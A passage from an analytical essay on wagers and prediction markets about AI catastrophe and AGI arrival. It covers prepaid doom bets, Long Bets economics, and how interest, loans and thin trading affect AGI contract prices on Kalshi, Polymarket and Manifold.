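Fear of doom may make default more likely. A believer who grows more frightened as the deadline approaches has a reason to spend everything on preventing the catastrophe, or on a last holiday. One commenter on Grilo's post thought this so rational that nobody should accept such a bet from him in good faith. Grilo considered the possibility but expected the world to look about as risky in 2027 as in 2024. Colbourn's charitable motive also reassured him.

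Colbourn had offered to bet up to $250,000, and several people wanted to lend, but he struggled to guarantee repayment. He considered four methods:

- He preferred to rely on his public reputation, which he valued more than the stakes, but accepted that strangers might not trust it.
- He could pledge his house, but had heard from someone who had consulted a lawyer that a court probably wouldn't enforce the contract.
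- Both sides could use an escrow agent, who would hold the money until the deadline, but they would have to trust the agent and the money would be tied up.
- A program on a blockchain could hold cryptocurrency, but it would need far more than the amount owed in case prices fell.

The last two methods defeat the purpose of the bet. If Colbourn locks up €20,000 to receive €10,000, he has €10,000 less to spend before the end than if he hadn't bet. Yudkowsky raised this objection in the comments. Colbourn replied that he already planned to keep about half his money for the long term, because he thought there was about a 50% chance of surviving. That is a fair answer given his beliefs, but it wouldn't help someone who put the chance of doom at 95% and wanted to spend nearly everything now. A house is better collateral because its owner can keep using it or rent it out.

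Another lender, bruce, used a conditional gift deed instead of a wager (*Legal template for conditional gift deed as an alternative to wagers*, 2025). bruce gave $5,000 to PauseAI's American branch in return for Colbourn's promise of two later gifts, $3,125 in July 2026 and $4,375 in January 2028, both adjusted for inflation. Each is due only if more than a billion humans are alive then, so a catastrophe well short of extinction would cancel the debt. The cost to Colbourn is about 21% a year, almost the same as in Grilo's bet, but paying in instalments puts less of the lender's money at risk in the final years. bruce published the template because others seemed to be put off by how hard such promises are to enforce, but warned that it guaranteed nothing.

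### Why these bets are about doom more than arrival

An ordinary bet on AGI's arrival will often work, because the winner can collect afterwards unless AGI has killed everyone or made money worthless, whereas someone who bets on the end of the world can collect only in advance. The end of the world is also easier to define than AGI. Caplan and Yudkowsky needed several clauses to cover unusual ways the world might end, but if people are still alive in 2030, they can settle the bet without arguing about Turing tests.

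Prepayment could still work for bets on arrival, and the terms would reveal more about the bettors' beliefs than in a bet on doom. If AGI arrives peacefully, the loan is cancelled but the sceptic's alternative investment would have survived, so the repayment has to reflect the chance of arrival. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of AGI within five years at 30% and can earn 5% a year elsewhere. Lending $100 makes sense only if the agreed repayment is at least $182. A borrower who puts the chance at 60% would expect to repay $73 on average, so both should be pleased with the trade. If only doom cancelled the loan, a sceptic who would otherwise save the money would need a repayment of just $128, whatever chance of doom they believe in.

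People who doubt that AGI is near have mostly offered bets without prepayment. Marcus and Wadhwa (2022) describe an offer that Gary Marcus, a critic of current AI methods, made to Elon Musk. One of its tests was whether AI could convert arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer could check. Vivek Wadhwa matched the stake and other experts raised the total to $500,000, but Musk didn't reply.

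Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu bet on milestones instead of AGI itself. One of their offers, reproduced in Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, gave 3:1 odds in their favour that at most one item on a list would happen by January 1, 2030. The list included a score above 80% on every part of MMLU, a broad exam, and a training run costing about $1 billion. The market gave them a 1.9% chance of winning. They had made a similar offer at even odds for 2026. In the comments on Manifold's market on that version, Barnett wrote that they would very likely lose. He thought his timelines had been too long, and also that he had failed to notice that existing trends would carry AI past the milestones. The loss therefore reflects the choice of milestones as well as progress toward AGI.

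The writer Freddie deBoer proposed betting that the American economy would still look normal on February 14, 2029. According to Manifold, he would win only if every condition on a long list held. For example, unemployment must be no higher than 18%, and GDP must be between 30% below and 35% above its February 2026 level. The ranges are wide, but ten independent conditions with a 97% chance each would all hold only 74% of the time.

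### Bets in which nobody pays until the end

The largest of these bets on AI's effects relies entirely on the parties' honour. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records the terms they agreed on August 15 and 16, 2026. The philosopher William MacAskill staked $10,000 on very fast growth, and Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $25,000 each. The economist Benjamin Moll staked $40,000 against it, and Andrew Ho staked $200,000. The stakes total $60,000 for fast growth and $240,000 against, so both sides break even if the chance of fast growth is 20%.

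The fast-growth side wins if American GDP per person, after inflation, is at least 15% higher in any quarter up to the end of 2033 than its highest level up to a year earlier. The bet uses the earlier peak so that an ordinary recovery from a recession doesn't count. The bettors agreed to exclude AI systems from the population, in case official statisticians include them. The bet settles as soon as official figures show such a quarter, or in early 2034 if none has appeared. The bettors are in three separate pairs, and the loser in each pair then pays the winner directly, with the stakes adjusted for inflation. If MacAskill wins, Moll's money goes to a charity.

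Nobody puts money into escrow, so all five bettors can keep theirs invested. Locking up $300,000 without interest for seven and a half years would have cost them about $100,000, assuming a 4% return a year. On an exchange that paid no interest, the no-trade band over that period would be about 25 cents wide. Under this bet's terms, someone who put the chance of fast growth at 18% would still have a reason to bet against it. The break-even chance of 20% assumes that a dollar is worth the same after a boom. If it were worth half as much, the break-even chance would be 33%.

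Caplan's bet with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, works in much the same way. According to Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky wins $5,000 if world output in any year through 2044 is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise, Caplan wins $1,000. Both sides break even if Karnofsky has a one in six chance of winning. Quadrupling output in 20 years would take growth of about 7.2% a year.

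Both sums rise with inflation, and the loser must pay within three months of a clear result. Caplan judges the bet himself, and has promised to count output that official statistics miss, such as things AI systems build in space. If either man dies first, backup judges will still name a winner, but the loser will not have to pay. Karnofsky is betting partly on catastrophe, but he will get nothing if the catastrophe kills him or Caplan.

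### Long Bets

Bettors who don't fully trust each other can have a third party hold the stakes. Jeff Kaufman's *Long Term Bets* describes three arrangements: a handshake, a shared investment account that goes to the winner, and the Long Now Foundation's Long Bets service.

Under *The Rules of Long Bets*, each side donates at least $200 to the Long Now Foundation when the bet begins. The stakes must be equal, and the bet must last at least two years. The foundation invests the money, keeps half the growth to run the service, and gives the rest of the money to the winner's chosen charity, though it can't legally guarantee this.

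| Type of bet | Who holds the money | Who gets the return on it |
|---|---|---|
| Prepaid | The believer, or a charity that spends it | The believer, if they invest it |
| Handshake | Each bettor keeps their own stake | Each bettor |
| Shared account | Both bettors | The winner |
| Long Bets | The foundation | Half to the foundation, half to the winner's charity |

In the first wager on Long Bets, *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002), Mitch Kapor bet Ray Kurzweil that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The $20,000 at stake will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if he loses. Kapor argued that much human knowledge comes from having a body and emotions and never gets written down, so a machine can't learn it from books. Kurzweil expected exponential progress in computing and brain scanning to let engineers copy the brain's methods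 well before the deadline.

The even stakes imply that each man put in about $10,000. In *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*, Gwern assumes that the foundation's fund earns 3% a year after the foundation takes its cut, while stocks earn 7%. At those rates, the $20,000 becomes about $44,400 in 27 years, but $10,000 in stocks would become about $62,100, so even a bettor certain to win could have raised more for charity by investing alone.

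Gwern's general rule is that a bettor with probability p of winning should bet only if 2p × 1.03ᵗ is greater than 1.07ᵗ, where t is the length of the bet in years.

| Length of bet | Chance of winning needed |
|---|---|
| 2 years | 54% |
| 5 years | 60% |
| 10 years | 73% |
| 15 years | 89% |
| 18 years | 99% |

Beyond about 18 years, no degree of confidence is enough to break even. Kaufman's *Long Bets by Confidence Level* allows longer bets because it assumes that the foundation's fund also earns 7% before the foundation takes half. A bettor who is 60% confident then breaks even at six years, and one who is 90% confident breaks even at 32. By that method, Kapor and Kurzweil each needed to be at least 86% sure of winning, so their estimates had to differ by at least 72 percentage points.

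Few people have accepted these terms. Gwern counted 29 bets in the service's first 15 years, and in February 2017 one bet between Warren Buffett and a hedge-fund manager made up about 96% of the money outstanding. Those two bought Treasury bonds themselves instead of using the foundation's fund, and later switched to shares in Buffett's company. Gwern set aside $1,200 to bet against predictions that looked foolish, but few if any of their authors accepted. He recommended allowing uneven odds and investing the stakes in a share index, or else closing the service. His figures are from 2017, but the arithmetic still applies to any bet under the same rules.

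### What one bet can reveal

A private bet shows who disagrees, which a market price doesn't, and both sides have to agree on what would settle it. The growth bettors spent two days working out how to treat recessions and AI populations, and their record of the terms links to the posts where they did so. Anyone can now check whether MacAskill and Moll act consistently with what they signed.

A bet's odds carry less information than a market price. If money keeps its value, the growth bet shows that one side puts the chance above 20% and the other below it, but either side's estimate could be far from 20%. Bettors also tend to have unusual views. One commenter on Grilo's post expected never to make a bet in an open marketplace, because people with more extreme opinions on either side would rather bet with each other.

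Competition would also have improved Colbourn's terms. Several commenters offered to lend to him as Grilo had, one of them up to six figures, and in a market they would have undercut one another. If that had pushed the return down to 10% a year after inflation, he would owe about €14,200 instead of €20,000. Another commenter objected to people accepting bad financial terms for publicity and presenting the result as a statement of belief. Colbourn's terms illustrate the problem, although he was open about his motives. He had hoped to bet against someone who wanted AI development to speed up, since that would have sent a stronger signal than a bet with someone who shared many of his concerns.

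A bet can't change its odds as evidence arrives, either. Kapor and Kurzweil's stakes on the Turing test are still even, as they were in 2002. The rules in *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) require a computer to persuade at least two of three judges that it is human after two-hour text interviews, and to rank as at least as human as two of the three people taking part. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* describes a study in which GPT-4.5 usually passed for a human, though under different rules. By July 2025, Kurzweil's chance of winning was 60% on Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, and in October AI's chance of passing was 85% on a Metaculus question written by Barnett (2020).

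## What happened when AGI contracts were traded

Kalshi, Polymarket and Manifold have all run markets on the arrival of AGI, but they differ in what they offer traders whose funds are tied up until a market resolves. Kalshi pays interest on its contracts about OpenAI announcing AGI, while Polymarket pays none on its AGI contracts. Manifold lends traders mana against their positions in *AGI When?*, a market on the year an AI system will be able to pass a strict Turing test. That market also has a pool of M30,000 for people to trade against.

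| | Kalshi: OpenAI by a deadline | Polymarket: OpenAI before 2027 | Manifold: *AGI When?* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with the wait | Interest, for eligible US users | None | Free daily loans, up to a cap |
| Total traded | Over $800,000 | $78,000 | M1.1 million |
| Gap between bid and offer | 1 to 5 cents | About 1 cent | The market maker always quotes a price |
| Latest price | 5% before 2027, 29% before 2028, 45% before 2030 | 12% | 2036 or 2038, on average |

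Kalshi's spreads date from March 2026, Manifold's expected year from February or March, and the other trading figures from May or June.

### Small stakes

By June 2026, 504 people had traded Polymarket's contract, according to Struct, which tracks trades on the platform. Their 3,371 transactions averaged about $23. Struct also shows that in May one trader bought 15 YES contracts at 12 cents each and sold them within about an hour at 11 cents. The trader lost 27 cents, or 14% of a $1.88 stake, including what appear to be fees.

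In another trade that week, one person paid $50 for 56 NO contracts and another paid $6 for the matching YES contracts. With seven and a half months to wait and 4% interest available elsewhere, buying NO made sense only for someone who put the chance of an announcement below 8.4%, and buying YES only for someone who put it above 11.3%, so anyone whose estimate fell between the two had no reason to trade.

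Many people bet on AI when the contract settles soon. At about the same time, Polymarket traders had put $1.82 million into a contract on whether Anthropic would have the best model at the end of June, about 23 times as much. Drew's *When Will We Reach AGI*, apparently written in December 2025, reports that bets on OpenAI's latest model had reached nearly $10 million. The shorter wait doesn't explain the whole difference, because these contracts also have clearer questions and a steady supply of news.

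Polymarket's previous AGI contract attracted more trading. According to Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI in 2025*, about 1,000 people traded $358,000 of it before it expired, in transactions averaging $68. The $78,000 is not yet a final total, because that contract has seven months left. In one of the previous contract's last trades, a holder of 1,750 NO contracts sold at 99.9 cents while a holder of YES sold the same number at 0.1 cents. The contracts cancelled in pairs, and the NO holder gave up $1.75 to get about $1,748 without waiting for settlement.

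The small amounts on offer also discourage research. Suppose someone in June put the chance of an announcement before 2027 at 5% while NO cost 88 cents. A NO contract would return about 8% on average over seven months, compared with 2.3% from a deposit. But Struct listed only $9,139 of liquidity in the market. Even if that had all been NO contracts at 88 cents, buying all of them would have earned, on average, about $515 more than a deposit.

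Traders may also worry that they are betting against insiders. Drew describes companies scrambling to stop employees from betting on confidential information. A contract on OpenAI's announcement is especially exposed to insider trading because some staff would know about the announcement in advance and a few would decide when to make it.

### Kalshi's three deadlines

Kalshi lists contracts on whether OpenAI will announce AGI before 2027, 2028 or 2030. Data aggregators put their open interest in June 2026 at about 122,000, 93,000 and 64,000 contracts, respectively. Each contract is backed by one dollar, so traders had up to $279,000 locked up. Paying 3.5% interest on that amount would cost Kalshi less than $10,000 a year.

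Octagon AI, a site that analyses Kalshi contracts, recorded YES and NO prices shortly before mid-March. The spread is the amount by which the two prices together exceed a dollar.

| Deadline | YES | NO | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2027 | 16 cents | 85 cents | 1 cent |
| Before 2028 | 28 cents | 73 cents | 1 cent |
| Before 2030 | 48 cents | 57 cents | 5 cents |

The most distant deadline had the widest spread and, in June, the least open interest, even though Kalshi pays the same interest on all three contracts. This fits the theory that waiting discourages trade. But prices near 50 cents also move more when people change their minds, which gives anyone posting offers there a reason to set a wider spread. That might make the spread on the last deadline twice as wide as on the first, but it is unlikely to make it five times as wide.

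A buyer who paid 48 cents for YES could have sold it immediately for only 43. At 3.5% a year, interest would take about three years to cover that 5-cent spread.

The price of the 2030 contract hardly changed in the first half of 2026. It was 42% in early February, according to PredictStreet's *The Race to Singularity* (2026), 44% in April and about 45% in June. A stable price can mean that traders agree, or that few of them have a reason to correct it. The table shows which beliefs would lead different people not to trade at 45 cents with three and a half years to go, if they expected the price to stay near that level.

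| Trader | Beliefs that give no reason to trade |
|---|---|
| American saver who could earn 4% elsewhere | 44% to 46% |
| Saver abroad with the same alternative, who gets no interest | 37% to 52% |
| American investor who expects 10% from shares | 31% to 57% |

Because Kalshi pays interest, the price indicates an American saver's beliefs fairly precisely, but an investor's beliefs could still lie anywhere in a 26-point range.

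Prices for the nearer deadlines moved much more than the price for 2030. In April, Solflare showed a 15% chance of an announcement before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030. By June, the aggregators' figures were 5%, 29% and 45%. Subtracting the price for one deadline from the price for the next gives the chance of an announcement between the two.

| Period | April 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
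| 2026 | 15% | 5% |
| 2027 | 11% | 24% |
| 2028 or 2029 | 18% | 16% |

Traders seem to have started expecting the announcement about a year later, without becoming more doubtful that OpenAI would make one before 2030. This change would have been hidden if the only contract had been on 2030, and would have looked like a collapse of confidence in AGI if the only contract had been on 2027.

### One announcement, three prices

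All three platforms offered a contract on OpenAI announcing AGI before 2027, which allows a direct comparison.

| 2026 | Kalshi | Polymarket | Manifold |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 15 to 16% | – | 12% |
| April | 15% | – | – |
| May | – | 14% | 14% |
| June | 5% | 12% | – |

Manifold's figures deserve little weight because its *AI Singularity (props)* market had ten traders in March and a pool of M1,100 spread over several questions. Even so, its price for OpenAI was within a few points of Kalshi's, and by May Manifold and Polymarket had the same price.

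In June, however, Kalshi's price was 7 points below Polymarket's. Forgone interest could explain part of the gap. Suppose traders believed the probability was 5%, as Kalshi's price implied, and Polymarket's traders could earn 4% a year elsewhere. Over seven months, D is 0.977, so NO would be worth 0.95 × 0.977, or 92.9 cents. Polymarket's YES price could therefore rise to 7.1 cents before traders with that belief had a reason to buy NO.

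That accounts for about 2 of the 7 points. Interest would explain the whole gap only if Polymarket's traders could earn 14% a year elsewhere. It also can't explain why the gap opened when it did, because Kalshi's contracts already earned interest in April, when YES cost 15 cents.

The passing of time explains the fall in Polymarket's price better than the fall in Kalshi's. If OpenAI were equally likely to announce AGI in any month, a 15% chance in mid-April would shrink to about 12.5% by early June because fewer months remained. Polymarket's price was close to that. Kalshi's fell much further, either because its traders learned or decided something that Polymarket's traders hadn't, or because one low quote in a thin order book didn't reflect their views.

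The rules of the Kalshi and Polymarket contracts don't match exactly, because Polymarket also accepts a consensus of credible reporting. ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?*, which classifies contracts by their rules, describes Polymarket's as having several sources and no way to break a tie between them. A trader could have bought YES on Kalshi for 5 cents and NO on Polymarket for 88. If both contracts resolved the same way, the pair would pay a dollar by January, a return of 7.5% in seven months before fees.

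If an executive made an ambiguous remark and only Polymarket counted it, both positions in the pair would lose. After allowing for interest, about a 5% chance of this is enough to make the trade unattractive. Polymarket's broader rules also make YES more valuable there, so some of the price gap may reflect a real difference between the contracts.

In its commentary, Polymarket links the low odds to a deal that OpenAI renegotiated with Microsoft in April 2026, which removed payments that AGI would have triggered. Polymarket treats this as a sign that no breakthrough was close, but it could equally have made an announcement easier, since claiming AGI would no longer set off a dispute about money. Polymarket also says that bold remarks by Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, briefly raised the odds, although he doesn't speak for OpenAI and couldn't have settled the contract.

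Another comparison on Manifold shows how much the price of a market on OpenAI announcing AGI depends on what OpenAI chooses to call AGI. In May 2026, traders gave OpenAI a 14% chance of announcing AGI before 2027, but only a 3% chance that moderators would conclude AGI had arrived by then. Different people traded the two markets, so the gap is only a rough measure of how likely traders thought a premature announcement was.

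The 2025 contracts are the only ones here with a known result, and they ended without an announcement of AGI. During that year, a single M500 bet on NO lowered the price of Manifold's *Will OpenAI claim that it has achieved AGI in 2025?* from 23% to 15%. The lower price was closer to the outcome, but one outcome can't show whether either price was a reasonable forecast.

### Manifold's moving year

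*AGI When?* feeds the large countdown clock on Manifold's AI page, so it gets more attention than most markets on distant events. Its expected year for AGI has moved a lot.

| When | Expected year | Total traded by then |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2024 | 2032 | M650,000 |
| Early April 2025 | 2031 | M970,000 |
| About May 2025 | 2034 | M980,000 |
| February or March 2026 | 2036 and 2038 | M1.1 million |

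Two other readings are hard to reconcile with the rest. In about February 2025, a trader asked why the figure had gone from 2027 to 2029. The trader was probably quoting a median, because an average of 2027 would have required nearly all the probability to be on the next two or three years. The market has also shown 2046, most likely between mid-2025 and early 2026.

The 2046 figure can't represent what most traders believed. The last answer covers 2049 and later. If the other answers averaged 2030, the last one would need a price of 84% to produce an average of 2046. It would need only 21% for an average of 2034, 32% for 2036 and 42% for 2038. One large trade or a display error more likely explains the figure than a sudden consensus that AI wouldn't pass the test for more than 20 years.

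By the same arithmetic, an average exaggerates ordinary changes. Moving 15 points of probability from 2029 to the last answer makes the expected year three years later. In spring 2025, traders gave the years 2025 to 2029 a 62% chance, so the same change would have lowered that to 47% and probably moved the median by only a year or two.

The market would also show an average near 2037 if traders knew nothing about when AGI would arrive, because equal prices for every year from 2026 to 2049 give an average of 2037.5. Traders who don't bother to correct the prices of cheap, distant answers would pull the average towards that figure, so the readings of 2036 and 2038 don't necessarily reflect a considered view that AGI is ten years away. Drew describes Manifold's forecast as a coin flip around 2036, which would be right for a median but may not be for this average.

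### Thin trading, news or a strict test?

Between April and May 2025, the expected year moved from 2031 to 2034, while the total traded rose from about M970,000 to M980,000. Allowing for rounding, at most M20,000 of trading accompanied the three-year change. This suggests that a few people could move the expected year with little opposing trade, even though more than a thousand others had traded in the market at some point.

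In a comment from 2024 or earlier, one Manifold user had already complained about this, calling the market's format "still immature" because it had extra fees and no limit orders, and because traders had to sell all their shares in a given year at once. The price of 2043 was then three times that of 2042 or 2044, and it jumped to 13% as the user was writing. A rise from 3% to 13% for 2043 would make an expected year of 2032 about a year later.

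A larger subsidy might steady the price, but it doesn't bring in traders by itself. Manifold's copy of the Metaculus question on general AI, which also includes a strict Turing test, has a pool of M10,000, but only 23 people have ever traded it, for a total of M12,000. Its expected year was 2036.04 in April 2025 and 2036.38 a year later, and the total traded was the same to the nearest thousand on both dates. *AGI When?* has three times the pool but about 90 times as much trading, probably more because of the countdown clock than the subsidy.

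News is a poor explanation for the jump in spring 2025. After the study in which GPT-4.5 usually passed for a human, one trader bought M150 of shares in an early year in early April, but the expected year then moved later. Traders put the chance of AI passing Kapor and Kurzweil's version of the test by the end of 2029 at 58% in April, and a similar market stood at 60% in July. That chance should have fallen if traders had become more pessimistic about Turing tests.

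Disappointment with GPT-5 might have contributed to the later rise. Before its release, one trader asked how others would react if it didn't feel like a leap over GPT-4, and another replied that they would expect AGI a couple of years later. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, between the readings of 2034 and 2036. Without prices from the weeks around the release, it is unclear whether the market moved then.

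The strictness of the test has affected some trades. In early 2026, a Manifold trader sold M163 of shares, expecting a model to pass the test only years after AGI arrived. The trader shared the earlier doubts about whether anyone would run the test or train a model to pass it. Another trader was still 90% confident that the date would fall between August and December 2026.

But a stricter test alone doesn't seem to push the forecast back by many years. In October 2025, 175 Metaculus forecasters, who faced the same obstacles and staked no money, put the date at May 2029 in *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022). *Forecasting AGI* reports that Manifold's traders gave even odds of AGI before 2028 under a looser definition, apparently in early 2025. At that time, *AGI When?* had 62% on the years up to 2029, so its median was 2029 at the latest, and the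 stricter test added at most two years.

A market on which of two events will happen first doesn't involve an average. In April 2025, Manifold traders gave AGI a 33% chance of arriving before people returned to the Moon, 56% before fusion reactors and 69% before people walked on Mars. These prices look sensible relative to one another, but a single reading of each isn't enough to help date the changes in *AGI When?*.

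### Before and after the rule changes

Manifold ended its loans in May 2024, restored them around the middle of 2025 and briefly combined them with interest in January 2026. If loans help traders correct prices on distant events, the market should have become less active or less stable when the loans ended, and recovered when the loans returned.

There is little evidence of how the end of loans in May 2024 affected the market's price. Traders complained of wild swings at some point before September 2024, when one asked whether the price was finally stabilising. If those swings came before May, the price became steadier after the loans ended. But this was a new kind of market whose trading tools were still improving, which could also have steadied the price.

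Trading volume fell in 2025, even though loans became available. From autumn 2024 to April 2025, when there were no loans, people traded about M320,000, or roughly M50,000 a month. From then until early 2026, with loans available for most of the period, they traded between M7,000 and M17,000 a month. The number of traders stayed at about 1,100 throughout.

Trading may have fallen for reasons other than the loans. Manifold offered cash prizes on some markets until March 2025, and several well-known AI models came out that winter, so the earlier period may have been unusually busy. By 2026, traders had also had longer to settle into their positions. Separating the effect of the loans from these other causes would require comparing these markets with ones on similar subjects that resolve within weeks, where loans make little difference.

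The expected year doesn't help either. If tying up money for a long time is costly, the prices of low-priced answers should rise and draw the expected year towards 2037, and loans should let it move away again. But it was 2034 shortly before the loans returned and 2036 or later several months afterwards. Traders may have changed their minds in between, so this is at most weak evidence against a large effect.

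The forecast arrival year showed no obvious change around the interest trial in January 2026. It was about 2036 in December. Two readings from February or March gave 2036 and 2038, but they have the same comments beneath them, so they may have been taken only days apart. Any effect of the trial smaller than that two-year difference couldn't be detected. The trial also lasted only weeks, while Manifold was changing its borrowing limits and some users couldn't sell.

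The AGI prices from Kalshi and Polymarket don't allow a clean comparison of before and after a platform began paying holders. Kalshi had been paying interest for more than a year before the earliest AGI prices given here, and Polymarket's March 2026 list of markets eligible for holding rewards did not include AGI. If Polymarket added its AGI contracts to the list, a change in their prices relative to Kalshi's would be more informative about the effect of these payments than the 7-point gap in June, because the wording of both contracts could stay the same.
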